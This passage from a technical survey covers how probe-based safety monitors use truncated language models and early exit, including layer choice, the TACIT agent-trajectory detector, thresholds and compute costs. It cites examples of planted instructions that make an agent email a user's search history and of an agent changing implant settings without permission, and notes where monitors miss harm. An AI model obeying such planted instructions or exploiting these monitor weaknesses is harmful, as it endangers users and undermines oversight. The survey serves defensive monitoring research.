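The operator starts with a layer sweep on the full model. Reusing the best layer from a related model is risky. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) reports the best results at middle-to-late layers in the Llama 3.2 models, but slightly before the middle in Llama 3.1 8B. The sweep doesn't need much data. *Task- and dataset-specific information in protein language models* (Joeres, Senatorov and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for models that read chains of amino acids instead of words, 15% of a dataset was enough to identify a layer with at least 95% of the best layer's performance.

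The operator then picks the earliest layer that does about as well as the best, after deciding how much loss to accept. *TRACE* (2026), a method for monitoring text as a model writes it, picks the earlier layer when two tie exactly. PLMSommelier, software by Joeres and colleagues, takes the shallowest layer within 2% of the best. It repeats the choice with five random samples and warns the user if they lead to different layers. A monitor for rare harms needs a stricter rule, because a 2-point drop in accuracy on mostly harmless traffic could mean a rise in the false positive rate from 0.1% to about 2%.

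Thennal D K and colleagues show that deleting the upper layers takes three lines of code in Hugging Face's Transformers library. It is easy to cut one layer too low, because the library's list of activations begins with the token vectors before any layer has run. Entry 22 is therefore the output of the 22nd layer, which the code numbers 21. The normalisation step that follows the last layer in models such as Llama and Qwen can cause another error. After the cut, this step rescales the output of the 22nd layer, so a probe trained on the unscaled activations receives inputs that differ from its training data. The operator can remove the step or train the probe on the shortened model's output. Running a few texts through both the full and shortened models and comparing the probe's scores would expose either error.

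Finally, the operator refits the probe at the chosen layer and sets the threshold on separate examples. The common default of 0.5 will probably raise far too many alarms if half the training examples were harmful but harm is rare in the traffic.

The shortened model also uses less memory, though the reduction is smaller than the share of layers removed. The table that turns tokens into vectors has to stay, and in a small model it contains a large part of the parameters. Removing 12 of the 24 layers of Qwen 2.5 0.5B leaves 64% of its parameters.

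### Where it is useful

Truncation suits large jobs that need only labels, such as filtering a training dataset or searching old chat logs for misuse. Joeres and colleagues timed it on protein data. The last layer was best in only 21% of their 186 combinations of model and task, so truncation often improved accuracy as well. Where the best layer was shallow, the truncated models ran up to six times as fast. On tasks with deeper best layers, they processed up to twice as many sequences per second, but the whole job took only a little over 30% less time. The time spent on the sweep could explain the difference. If 15% of the data goes through the full model first and everything then goes through a model that is twice as fast, the total is $0.15 + 0.5 = 0.65$ of the original time.

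A truncated model can also monitor a system whose activations are unavailable. *PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) detects planted instructions using activations from the application's own model where it can. If that model is closed, like GPT-4, it runs the same text through a small open model such as Llama 3.1 8B and uses that model's activations instead. Such a detector has only the closed model's input and output text, so it can't detect anything the closed model represents internally but never expresses.

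The choice of backbone matters here. Zou and colleagues found no layer that worked well in the base (not instruction-tuned) version of Llama 3.1 8B, but Dong and colleagues got good results on a similar task from two base Qwen models. An operator should therefore test a backbone before deciding whether to use it.

A truncated model can't generate text, so it can't be prompted to explain a classification or answer a follow-up question about a borderline case. Adding another concept takes little extra work if a probe at or below the cut can detect it. Detecting a concept that becomes readable only in the deleted layers requires the original model, so it is worth keeping a copy.

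### Layer Enhanced Classification

Sawtell, Masterman and colleagues (2024), in *Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models*, applied this recipe to safety under the name Layer Enhanced Classification. They shortened each backbone to every possible depth and trained a linear classifier on the output. They call it penalised logistic regression, but the software they used fits a ridge classifier, which minimises

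$$\sum_i (y_i - w \cdot h_i - b)^2 + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2,$$

where $y_i$ is $+1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other, and $\alpha = 10$. The second term keeps the weights small, which matters when a classifier with 897 parameters has only 15 training examples. The sign of $w \cdot h + b$ gives the verdict. Unlike the output of logistic regression, this number is not an estimate of a probability.

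The content-safety data had 5,000 prompts, two thirds for training and one third for testing. Sawtell and colleagues trained on between 5 and 3,000 of them, and the table gives the highest F1 at each depth.

| Backbone | Best layer | Parameters kept | F1 at best layer | F1 at last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 12 of 24 | 64% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 7 of 16 | 56% | 0.96 | 0.94 |
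| Llama Guard 3 8B | 12 of 32 | 42% | 0.96 | 0.94 |

The two Llama Guard models, used in the normal way, scored 0.65 and 0.71 on the same test, and GPT-4o scored 0.82. The truncated Qwen model outscored GPT-4o after 15 training examples.

Sawtell and colleagues conclude that intermediate layers typically beat the last one. The margins in the table are at most 0.02, and they picked the best layers and training sizes by test-set score, which slightly favours those choices. The advantage also disappears when the classifier has to name the type of harm. In nine such comparisons, across three backbones and three levels of detail, the middle layer from the table beat the last layer twice, tied with it twice and lost to it five times, always by 0.02 or less. Truncation is still worthwhile if the middle layer only matches the last one.

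A more serious problem is that the unsafe prompts came from SALAD, a collection of harmful questions for testing models, while the safe ones were opening messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations. A probe could score well by learning to tell test questions from real messages. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) shows how easy this is. A classifier using features of Llama 3.1 8B's activations was 96.6% accurate at identifying which of 18 datasets a prompt came from. A linear probe for malicious prompts had an AUROC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, but 0.912 when it was tested on each dataset after training on the others.

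The drop can be much larger when probes are trained on only one dataset per class, as Sawtell and colleagues' were. When Wang and colleagues trained probes this way on seven models, the probes detected at most 31% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench, a dataset not used in training.

This makes the comparison with GPT-4o unfair, because GPT-4o had no chance to learn where the safe and unsafe prompts came from. It may also distort the choice of layer. If early layers distinguish the two sources, the sweep will show little loss from a shallow cut, and the operator may delete layers needed to recognise harm in new prompts. LMSYS-Chat-1M also contains messages flagged as unsafe, and using those as the harmful examples would have removed most of the difference in source.

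Some of the results are less exposed to this flaw. Naming the type of harm means telling SALAD prompts apart from one another, so recognizing that a prompt comes from SALAD doesn't help. Sawtell and colleagues also used examples from a single dataset to test detection of prompt injection, which is an attempt to make a chatbot break its instructions. Detection reached an F1 of 0.98 at layer 12 of Qwen 2.5 0.5B, but it had already reached 0.96 at layer 1, so the task may not require much understanding of the text.

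### TACIT

Jiao and Anderson built TACIT after finding that guard models' activations distinguish safe from unsafe tool use in ways their verdicts do not reflect. TACIT classifies complete agent trajectories, the records of everything an agent was told, did and got back from its tools. A frozen Qwen3-4B processes the trajectory in one forward pass. The simplest version uses a single linear probe at layer 22, with 5,121 parameters. Its input is the last token's activation concatenated with the average activation over all tokens.

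Jiao and Anderson used 9,487 trajectories from six benchmarks and set aside 1,900 for the final test. They kept trajectories with the same scenario and request on the same side of the split. Every benchmark contains both safe and unsafe trajectories, and the two classes within each benchmark counted equally in training. Recognising the benchmark therefore doesn't help a probe guess the label, although it could in Sawtell and colleagues' content-safety data.

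The results are in macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes, which penalises detectors that ignore one class. In AgentDojo, one of the six benchmarks, 82% of trajectories are safe. A detector that labelled every trajectory safe would get an F1 of about 90% for the safe class and 0 for the unsafe class, giving a macro-F1 of about 45%. The guard model Qwen3Guard scored 44.9% on AgentDojo.

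| Detector | Benchmarks represented in training | Benchmarks left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 38.4 | 40.8 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 52.2 | 51.8 |
| AgentDoG-4B | 62.3 | 61.1 |
| TACIT, one probe | 80.7 | 62.6 |
| TACIT, several probes averaged | 85.4 | 63.3 |
| TACIT, multi-layer | 86.2 | 65.7 |

The figures are percentages, averaged over the six benchmarks. Jiao and Anderson ran the guards as their developers released them, so "in training" applies only to TACIT. The guards' figures still differ between the columns because the second column covers all trajectories instead of just the test set. The multi-layer version selects the most useful coordinates from many layers and combines them, as SIREN does.

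In the first column, the best TACIT version leads the best released guard by 24 points. Thresholds explain a little of this lead. When Jiao and Anderson tuned a separate threshold for each guard on each benchmark, AgentDoG rose from 62.3 to 65.5, while TACIT used one threshold throughout. Most of the lead comes from training on the benchmarks' own trajectories, whether the verdict is read from a probe or from the model's written answer. Qwen3-4B, fully fine-tuned on the same trajectories to answer "safe" or "unsafe", scored 84.2, which is 3.5 points better than the single probe and 2 points worse than the multi-layer version. With Llama 3.1 8B as the backbone, fine-tuning scored 85.8, the single probe 81.6 and the multi-layer version 85.4. The probe took 0.36 hours to train, compared with 2.11 for fine-tuning.

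### What TACIT gains from truncation

In the layer sweep, a single probe reached its highest validation score, 80.9, at layer 22 of 36 and scored 79.0 at the last layer. Removing the top 14 layers therefore doesn't change the single-probe version's verdicts. The multi-layer version normally uses those layers too, so its score fell from 86.2 to 85.3 when it was restricted to the first 22, which is still higher than the score for full fine-tuning.

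Jiao and Anderson calculate that the cut skips $14/36$, or about 39%, of the forward pass, though they did not time a truncated model. They call the technique early exit, but because every trajectory stops at the same layer, an operator can delete the layers above it in advance.

They timed the full-depth version on one trajectory at a time. TACIT took 40 milliseconds, AgentDoG 53 and Qwen3Guard 215. Nearly all the difference comes from decoding. AgentDoG generates a two-token label, which takes one more pass than TACIT's score and adds 13 milliseconds. Qwen3Guard generates 13.2 tokens on average, which takes 12.2 more passes than TACIT at about 14 milliseconds each.

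An operator could avoid most of this delay without a probe by reading the guard's probability for the word "unsafe" instead of having it write an answer. The comparison therefore reflects the time spent generating a verdict more than any advantage of intermediate layers. Truncation would make TACIT even faster. If time fell in proportion to the number of layers, running 22 layers would take about 24 milliseconds.

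TACIT can also score an unfinished trajectory, which an operator needs to stop an agent before it does harm. In one example, a user asked for a note about a budget, and the note contained an instruction to email the user's search history to a stranger. The score rose from 0.31 after the request to 0.98 after the agent searched for the note, well before the email. In another, a patient asked an agent to optimise the settings of a neural implant, and the agent later changed them without permission. The score was 0.81 after the patient's request, before the agent had done anything wrong. Jiao and Anderson point out that similar requests appear in trajectories where the agent refuses, so a fixed threshold would also stop agents that were about to refuse.

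### Benchmarks left out of training

TACIT's lead nearly disappears on unfamiliar benchmarks. When Jiao and Anderson trained on five benchmarks and tested on the sixth, the multi-layer version averaged 65.7 and AgentDoG 61.1. The single probe barely beat AgentDoG on Qwen3-4B and scored lower than it on Llama 3.1 8B, at 58.3.

The single Qwen3-4B probe fell furthest on TraceSafe, from 77.5 to 41.7, which is below the roughly 50 expected from random guessing. TraceSafe's labels probably explain part of this drop. About 58% of its unsafe trajectories involve a mismatch between an action and the tool's description, such as a missing or ambiguous parameter name. These mismatches are rare in the other five benchmarks, so the probe had little chance to learn that they count as unsafe. The probe fell only from 95.0 to 85.4 on R-Judge, where many unsafe trajectories involve planted instructions, a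 risk that other benchmarks also cover.

Mixing safe and unsafe examples within each dataset therefore doesn't guarantee transfer. For malicious prompts, Fomin likewise found that accuracy on datasets containing both classes was 12.5 points lower when the tested dataset was left out of training.

The OpenAgentSafety benchmark tests the case where the monitored model's activations are unavailable. Its trajectories come from five other agents, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, so TACIT could use only their text. The single probe scored 67.9 with other OpenAgentSafety trajectories in its training data and 56.2 without them. AgentDoG, which was the best or nearly the best guard in both tests, scored 43.3 and 49.3 respectively.

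## Choosing the stopping depth for each input

A truncated model runs every input to the same layer, although some inputs are much easier to classify than others. A probe at layer 12 may be confident that a question about boiling pasta is harmless, while a question about a toxic chemical may need layer 20 or beyond. Early exit places probes at several depths and stops at the first one that is confident enough:

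1. Run the layers up to the first probe and compute its score $p$, the estimated probability that the concept is present.
2. Convert $p$ into a measure of confidence and compare it with the threshold for that depth.
3. If the confidence is above the threshold, return the verdict and stop.
4. Otherwise, run the layers up to the next probe and repeat. The last probe returns a verdict however unsure it is.

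The usual measure of confidence is the probability of the more likely class, $\max(p, 1-p)$. Some systems instead use the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely classes, or the entropy of the probabilities, which has to fall below its threshold because low entropy means high confidence. For a yes-or-no concept, these three measures are interchangeable because they all become less favourable to stopping as the score moves towards 0.5. For example, a score of 0.95 has a confidence of 0.95, a gap of 0.90 and an entropy of 0.29 bits. *Early Exit Is a Natural Capability in Transformer-based Models* (Shan, Meng and colleagues, 2024) describes another rule, patience, which stops once several layers in a row give the same answer.

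Suppose a 36-layer network has probes at layers 12, 20 and 36. If 60% of inputs stop at layer 12, 25% stop at layer 20 and 15% run to the end, the average depth is

$$0.60 \times 12 + 0.25 \times 20 + 0.15 \times 36 = 17.6 \text{ layers},$$

or 49% of the full depth. A model truncated at layer 18 would cost about the same and need only one probe, so early exit is worthwhile only if its verdicts are better than those at layer 18. They may not be. If readability has already levelled off by layer 12, the operator can simply stop every input there. Early exit helps when the deeper layers correct a minority of verdicts and the early probe is unsure about those inputs in particular.

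### Trading depth for errors

Lowering the confidence threshold lets more inputs stop early but also causes more wrong predictions. In *DeeBERT*, Xin, Tang and colleagues (2020) measured this tradeoff on BERT by attaching a classifier to every layer. They first trained the network for a task in the usual way, then froze it and trained the classifiers on the layers before the last. They chose three entropy thresholds per task using separate development data.

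| Task | Cautious threshold | Middle threshold | Lax threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 21% of time saved, 0.2 points lost | 40% saved, 0.6 lost | 47% saved, 2.1 lost |
| Whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) | 15% saved, 0.1 lost | 29% saved, 0.7 lost | 44% saved, 3.1 lost |
| Whether one text follows from another (RTE) | 9% saved, 0.4 lost | 11% saved, 0.6 lost | 33% saved, 3.2 lost |

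On film reviews, a 40% saving lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, and a 47% saving lowered it by 2.1 points. DistilBERT, a smaller network trained to imitate BERT, lost 1.4 points on the same task for an estimated 40% saving, so varying the depth did better there than shrinking the network for every input.

Accuracy weighs both kinds of error equally, which doesn't suit a monitor for rare harms. Nearly all of its traffic is harmless, so nearly all of the compute saved comes from harmless inputs that stop early. The operator can therefore allow early exits only for the verdict "harmless" and send everything else to the last probe. Every alarm then comes from the last probe, so the false positive rate can't exceed that probe's.

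Clearing inputs at earlier layers can raise the miss rate but can't lower it. Suppose the last probe misses 10% of harmful inputs, the exit at layer 12 wrongly clears 2%, and the exit at layer 20 wrongly clears another 1%. The combined miss rate is between 10% and 13%, depending on how many of the cleared inputs the last probe would also have missed. Xin and colleagues found that predictions from different layers were highly correlated and that other layers seldom corrected a wrong one. If safety probes behave the same way, the combined rate would be closer to 10%.

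### Overthinking

Early exit in deep networks began with image classifiers. *BranchyNet* (Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung, 2017) added side branches with early exits to three networks and trained all the exits together. In LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, 94% of images left at the first exit. The network ran 4.7 times as fast on a graphics processor, and its accuracy stayed at about 99.2%. In a 110-layer network for photographs, 45% of images still went through the whole network. That network ran 1.9 times as fast, and its accuracy fell from 80.7% to 79.2%.

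These speeds are for one image at a time. If the software processes inputs in batches and waits for the slowest, most of the gain disappears. In the 36-layer example, the chance that a batch of 32 contains at least one input that needs the full depth is $1 - 0.85^{32}$, or about 99.4%. The software can avoid this by removing finished inputs from the batch, but a truncated model doesn't have the problem.

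Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, proposed a further reason to stop early, which they call overthinking. A network overthinks when an intermediate classifier already has the right answer, so the remaining layers waste computation and sometimes replace that answer with a wrong one. Kaya and colleagues attached six intermediate classifiers to a network that sorts small photographs into 200 classes. The network's final classifier was right for 59% of the images, but at least one of the seven classifiers was right for 75%.

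An exit rule can't recover most of that difference, because it can't determine which classifier is right. The right answers that later layers overturned had an average confidence of about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for other right answers, so they seldom triggered an exit. With the network frozen, exits that used at most 75% of the full computation matched the full network's accuracy, at 58.5%, but accuracy fell to 44.2% when they used at most 50%. Training the network together with its exits raised these accuracies to 63.1% and 56.2%, but an operator who probes a model that also serves users would normally have to keep it frozen.

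Counting an input as solved if any layer gets it right is even less informative when there are only two possible answers, because seven random guesses would include the right one 127 times out of 128. The same objection applies to the "ideal" exit layer in Shan and colleagues' study, which is the earliest layer whose output matches the last layer's. For BERT on a duplicate-question task, the ideal exit was on average layer 2.04 of 12, but random guesses between two classes would also first match at the second layer on average.

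When Shan and colleagues tried real exit rules on ordinary BERT and RoBERTa models, the rules stopped far from the ideal layer and seemed to give no real speed-up. They applied the last layer's classifier at every depth, whereas Xin and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each depth. This difference suggests that each early exit from a frozen network needs its own trained probe.

Stopping early can also avoid an attack that takes effect late in the network. Kaya and colleagues tested a network with a planted trigger, a small white square that made it label almost any image "dog". On images with the square, the fourth intermediate classifier was 87% accurate, but the last layer was only 12% accurate. Early exits raised accuracy on these images to 84%.

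### The model's own answer or a separate verdict

Much of the work on early exit in language models aims to produce the same next token as the full model, but from an intermediate layer. Confident Adaptive Language Modeling (CALM), a well-known method from 2022, chooses a depth for each token. *Two-dimensional early exit optimisation of LLM inference* (Hůla, Adamczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports that CALM achieved up to a threefold speed-up.

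An early exit in text generation succeeds if it produces the same token as the full model. A concept probe is judged against its own labels instead of the last layer's output, so a probe on a middle layer may be more accurate than one on the last layer. The two uses also require very different amounts of computation.

The usual way to check whether a model's predicted token has settled is to score all of the roughly 150,000 tokens in its vocabulary. Kaplan (2026), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, calculates that one such check takes as much computation as 5.0 layers in a 28-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters, and 2.4 layers in one with 7 billion. Checking after each of the smaller model's first 27 layers would take as much computation as 135 layers, far more than running the whole model. Kaplan also tried a linear classifier that predicted from the activations whether an exit was acceptable.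 Its AUROC was 0.59 to 0.75, compared with 0.78 to 0.85 for the full vocabulary check.

A linear concept probe needs only one multiplication per number in the activation, so an operator could use one at every layer with little extra computation. But each additional exit is another chance to clear a harmful input by mistake.

Early exits also complicate text generation, because attention at each layer reads vectors, called keys and values, that the same layer computed for earlier tokens. If an earlier token stopped at layer 12, it has no keys and values for layer 20. The usual fix computes the missing keys and values from the token's layer-12 activation, as if the skipped layers would have left it unchanged. Shan and colleagues found that the resulting errors spread from token to token. Short outputs were fine, but in long ones the model tended to repeat itself and fail to stop.

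Early exits can still seriously reduce accuracy when they require a confidence check. Kaplan gave three models 60 arithmetic problems, and each solved all of them when run in full. With exits at half depth and a confidence threshold of 0.7, the models solved 10, 12 and 28. For the model that solved 12, 87% of the tokens chosen at the early exit were among the full model's likely tokens, a higher share than on any of the other six kinds of text. Only a few tokens in an answer contain the result, so errors there barely affect the average. Agreement between an early-exit monitor and its last probe can mislead in the same way. When almost all traffic is harmless, the two will nearly always agree, however the monitor classifies the harmful inputs.

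Classifying a whole prompt at once avoids the missing keys and values, because all the tokens stop at the same layer or, if the probe's result there is inconclusive, continue together. A monitor that follows a text as it grows can still run into the problem if it has stopped at layer 12 for 500 tokens and then needs layer 20 for the next one. It can compute the missing keys and values exactly by storing the layer-12 activations and running all of them through the upper layers when needed, but this postpones the computation for those tokens instead of avoiding it.

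### Running the deeper layers only when needed

An intermediate probe can also determine whether the network should produce any output. The assistant in *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (Talukder and Haque, 2026) listens to a conversation and occasionally offers a hint of one to three words, such as a name the user is trying to remember. Only 12% of the pauses in the test conversations called for a hint. A classifier at layer 6 or 10 of a 16-layer model determines whether to offer one. If so, the same forward pass continues through the remaining layers and the model writes the hint. Because every prompt token has reached the same layer, no keys or values are missing when the pass continues.

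If the classifier sits at layer $k$ of $L$ and fires on a share $g$ of inputs, the average cost before the model writes any hint is

$$\frac{k}{L} + g\left(1 - \frac{k}{L}\right)$$

forward passes. A separate classifier in their comparison fired at 13% of pauses. At that rate, the average is 0.46 of a pass for a classifier at layer 6 and 0.67 for one at layer 10.

Processing all 28,058 pauses took 0.75 hours with the classifier at layer 6, 1.01 hours with it at layer 10, and 1.32 hours with two separate models of the same size. Over three training runs, the classifier's F1 averaged 0.785 at layer 6 and 0.802 at layer 10, while the separate classifier scored 0.800. Talukder and Haque trained the shared model for both jobs, so the results don't show how well a probe on a frozen model would do.

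The design saves computation because most pauses need no output. A chatbot has to answer most requests, so confidently classifying one as harmless at layer 12 would save no computation, since the remaining layers must still run to produce the answer.

### Stopping partway through the text

The method of Hůla and colleagues can save computation by reading less of the text as well as running fewer layers. It adds one sentence at a time and runs a few more layers with each addition. For a text of 10 sentences and a network of 30 layers, it runs the first sentence through 3 layers, then the first two sentences through 6 layers, and so on. If it stops after five sentences, it has run them through 15 layers, which is 75 of the 300 possible sentence-layer steps, or 25%.

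At each step, the method measures a classifier's confidence as the gap between the scores of its two most likely classes. It ignores gaps below a threshold and adds the others to a running total for the predicted class. It stops when any class's total passes a second threshold.

The table shows how many times less computation the method needed on customer reviews, using four frozen models and allowing a loss of 2 points of accuracy.

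| Task | One fixed layer | Layers and sentences together |
|---|---|---|
| Game reviews, 2 classes | 2.2 to 3.2 | 3.1 to 5.8 |
| Mixed reviews, 3 classes | 2.0 to 2.7 | 3.3 to 4.6; one model missed the accuracy target |
| Amazon reviews, 5 classes | 1.9 to 2.9 | 2.1 to 2.5; two models missed the accuracy target |

The middle column uses the same layer for every input, as a truncated model does, so an exit rule that varied the depth might do better. Hůla and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they describe it as the best that any layer-by-layer exit rule could achieve. After they fine-tuned the models, the combined method kept its lead on game reviews, roughly tied on mixed reviews and did worse on Amazon reviews. The figures count sentence-layer steps rather than time, because timing the methods fairly would require custom GPU code.

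Reviews suit this method because their sentiment usually builds up from sentence to sentence. But a harmful request can come at the end of a long, innocent text, and a monitor that stopped after the fifth sentence would miss it. Stopping at a shallow layer is safer in this respect, because the probe still has access to every token.

### Setting the thresholds

Early classifiers can be confidently wrong, so one threshold for all depths is risky. Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) found in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* that the lower layers of the four language models they tested were often overconfident in wrong answers. They therefore allowed no exits in the first half of the network (before layer 16 of 32). Phan and colleagues' probes were also poorly calibrated at low layers. Calibrating each probe separately and giving it its own threshold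 would reduce the problem.

The deeper probes need thresholds that suit the inputs that reach them. The easy inputs have left by layer 20, so a false positive rate measured on all inputs will probably understate the rate for those that remain. Training has the same mismatch, because the usual method trains every classifier equally on easy and hard examples, as He, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *COSEE*. They instead simulate the exits during training and weight each example in proportion to $e^{-\beta|m - m^*|}$, where $m$ is the classifier's layer, $m^*$ is the layer where the example would exit and $\beta$ controls how quickly the weight falls off. Each classifier then learns mostly from examples that are likely to exit near it.

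A suitable threshold also depends on the language and type of request. Kaplan looked for the lowest threshold at which 90% of tokens produced by early exit were acceptable to the full model. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it was 0.30 for arithmetic problems, 0.89 for explanations in English and 0.98 for explanations of the same topics in Chinese. A single threshold for all three would have to be 0.98, which would reduce early exits on arithmetic from 96% of tokens to 50%. These results are for token prediction, but they are a good reason to check a concept probe's early exits separately for each language and type of request.

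Wynn and colleagues chose their threshold with a statistical guarantee, using a method called Learn-then-Test. The operator defines a loss between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one, and picks a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$. For every candidate threshold, a statistical test on fresh labelled examples checks whether the average loss could still exceed $\varepsilon$. Among the thresholds that pass, after a correction for testing several, the operator can take the one that saves the most computation. If $R(\hat\lambda)$ is the true average loss at the chosen threshold $\hat\lambda$, then

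$$\Pr\bigl(R(\hat\lambda) \le \varepsilon\bigr) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

Wynn and colleagues used this to protect language models from misleading examples in their prompts. With these examples, accuracy often peaked at an intermediate layer and then fell, which is a case of overthinking. Their loss was the error with the examples minus the error without them, so it was negative when the examples helped. Earlier work had counted all negative losses as zero. Wynn and colleagues instead rescaled the loss from between −1 and 1 to between 0 and 1, which kept the information about improvements. At a tolerance of 0.05, their method ran 53% fewer layers on average than the earlier approach, and the measured risk stayed within the tolerance.

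The guarantee covers only the average over inputs like those in the calibration data. Wynn and colleagues found that the risk could exceed the tolerance on prompts with misleading examples, even when the overall risk was within it. A guarantee on the average is also almost useless for detecting rare harms. If 1 input in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that declares every input harmless at the first exit has an average error of 0.01% and would meet a tolerance of 0.1%.

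The operator should therefore set a separate limit on the share of harmful inputs that the early exits clear. If the threshold is fixed in advance and the early exits clear none of 59 independent harmful examples, then by the bound given earlier for false positive rates, that share is below 5% with 95% confidence. The guarantee doesn't extend to inputs unlike those examples, which attackers can still write.

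### Varying the probe instead of the depth

*Beyond Linear Probes* applies the same stopping rule inside the probe. Its truncated polynomial classifier starts with a linear probe and adds terms of higher degree only when the score is uncertain. For an activation $z$, averaged over the prompt's tokens, the score up to degree $n$ is

$$P_n(z) = w_0 + w \cdot z + \sum_{k=2}^{n} \sum_{r=1}^{R} \lambda_{k,r}\,(u_{k,r} \cdot z)^k.$$

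Each $u_{k,r}$ is a learned direction and each $\lambda_{k,r}$ is a learned weight. The degree-2 terms make this a quadratic probe, which could solve the earlier payment example. Training fits the terms one degree at a time and freezes those of lower degree, so the probe is a usable classifier when cut off at any degree. The monitor stops as soon as $\sigma(P_n(z))$ is at most $\tau$ or at least $1 - \tau$, for a chosen $\tau$ below 0.5.

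*Beyond Linear Probes* reports that a polynomial probe with five degrees and $R = 64$ scored only 0.04 to 1.35 F1 points higher than a linear probe across four models on WildGuardMix, a large set of harmful and harmless prompts. On Gemma 3 27B, stopping early often gave about the same F1 as the full polynomial while using only slightly more parameters per prompt than a linear probe.

This reduces the computation for the probe but not for the network beneath it, because every prompt still has to reach the probed layer. The probe already needs little computation. Gemma's activations have 5,376 numbers, so each extra degree adds about 344,000 weights, and the full polynomial has about 1.4 million. A single layer of the model has roughly 400 million weights and applies them to every token, while the probe applies its weights once per prompt. After running the network to the probed layer, an operator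 could evaluate all five degrees every time with almost no extra computation, although the paper found that adding terms doesn't always improve the classification.

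## How much computation is saved

A probe's computation is negligible compared with the network's, so the saving depends almost entirely on which layers run and for which inputs. Qwen3-4B, the backbone of TACIT, can serve as an example. It has 36 layers, activations of 2,560 numbers and 4.02 billion parameters, according to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026).

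### The cost of one request

Multiplying an activation by a matrix of weights takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, so a network with $N$ parameters needs about $2N$ FLOPs per token. A linear probe on one layer has a single weight for each of the $d$ numbers in the activation. Per token, the costs are

$$\text{backbone} \approx 2N \approx 8.0 \times 10^9, \qquad \text{probe} \approx 2d = 5{,}120.$$

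The backbone does about 1.6 million times as much arithmetic as the probe.

The $2N$ rule leaves out the computation attention uses to compare a token with all the earlier ones. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) lists 32 attention heads of width 128 for Qwen3-4B, so across the model's 36 layers, each earlier token adds about $4 \times 32 \times 128 \times 36 \approx 590{,}000$ FLOPs. Over a 1,000-token prompt, this raises the total by less than 4%. A token 13,600 tokens into a text requires twice as many FLOPs as the rule gives. Every layer does an equal share of this extra computation, so a truncated model still saves the same fraction.

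Suppose a user sends a 1,000-token prompt and gets a 300-token answer. Without a monitor, prefill takes 8.0 trillion FLOPs and decoding takes 2.4 trillion. The table shows how much computation it takes to check the prompt.

| Arrangement | Extra FLOPs | Relative to prefill | Relative to the whole request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate guard model of the same size | 8.0 trillion, plus decoding its verdict | +100% | +77% |
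| Separate copy truncated at layer 22 | 4.9 trillion | +61% | +47% |
| Reuse, with a linear probe on every prompt token | 5 million | +0.00006% | +0.00005% |

(The trillions for prefill are about 10% too high, because the output step, with 389 million weights, has to run only at the last prompt token. The ratio of 61% allows for this.)

The guard's forward pass takes 1.6 million times as much computation as the probe if the operator reuses activations, but only 1.6 times as much if the operator has to run 22 layers to get them. The claim that probes are "a million times cheaper" than guard models therefore applies only to the computation a probe adds to a model that is running anyway. Someone sorting an archive, with no user to answer, has to run the 22 layers and saves 39% of a full pass, plus any decoding.

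A guard that also checks the answer processes all 1,300 tokens, which doubles the computation for the request. If it started again from the beginning at every check, with a check after every 50 tokens of the answer, it would process 7,050 tokens in total. Cunningham and colleagues avoid most of this repeated computation by caching the guard's earlier work as the answer grows.

The guard can also be much smaller than the model it protects. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) cites a project that shrank a guard from 7 billion parameters to 67 million, with some loss of safety. A guard of that size would add less than 2% to the computation Qwen3-4B needs for prefill, so reusing the model's intermediate layers instead would save only a little.

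### Stopping a flagged request

Halting the monitored model at layer 22 when the probe fires sounds like a way to save the other 14 layers as well. If the probe flags a share $g$ of requests and stops them at layer $k$ of $L$, the saving as a share of all prefill is

$$g\left(1 - \frac{k}{L}\right) = 0.001 \times \frac{14}{36} \approx 0.04\%$$

at a flag rate of 0.1%. Blocked requests also need no answer. In the example, each one avoids 3.1 trillion FLOPs of prefill and 2.4 trillion of decoding. Averaged over all requests, that is 5.5 billion out of 10.4 trillion, or 0.05%. Had the blocked requests been heading for answers ten times as long, the saving would still be under 0.3%.

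An operator who lets prefill finish before blocking a request saves 0.02% instead of 0.05%, a difference that hardly justifies changing a server to abandon requests between layers. To save 10% of prefill this way, the monitor would have to stop 26% of requests, nearly all of which would be harmless on ordinary traffic.

### Published counts

Cunningham and colleagues similarly calculate that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs $2Ld \approx 377{,}000$ FLOPs per token, compared with about 8 billion for a forward pass through Gemma 3 4B, which they use as an example of a small guard model.

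The probe needs about 667,000 FLOPs per token, because the released model has 62 layers and a width of 5,376. The figure of 377,000 wrongly assumes 46 layers and a width of 4,096. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) lists 46 layers for the previous generation, Gemma 2 27B. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives 1,416 million parameters for the table of token vectors and a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, which implies a width of about 5,400.

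With the correction, the small guard needs 12,000 times as much computation as the probe, instead of 21,000 times, so the probe still takes almost no computation by comparison. The ratio depends heavily on the probe's design. A probe on just one of the 62 layers would raise it to about 740,000.

Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, derive a formula for a different kind of detector. Their classifier takes the last prompt token's activation at several layers and measures how close it lies to the average safe prompt and the average harmful one. If it reads $K$ layers and distinguishes $c$ classes, its cost relative to prefill is

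$$\frac{Kc}{s\,\bigl(2v + L(3d_{\text{ff}} + 4d)\bigr)},$$

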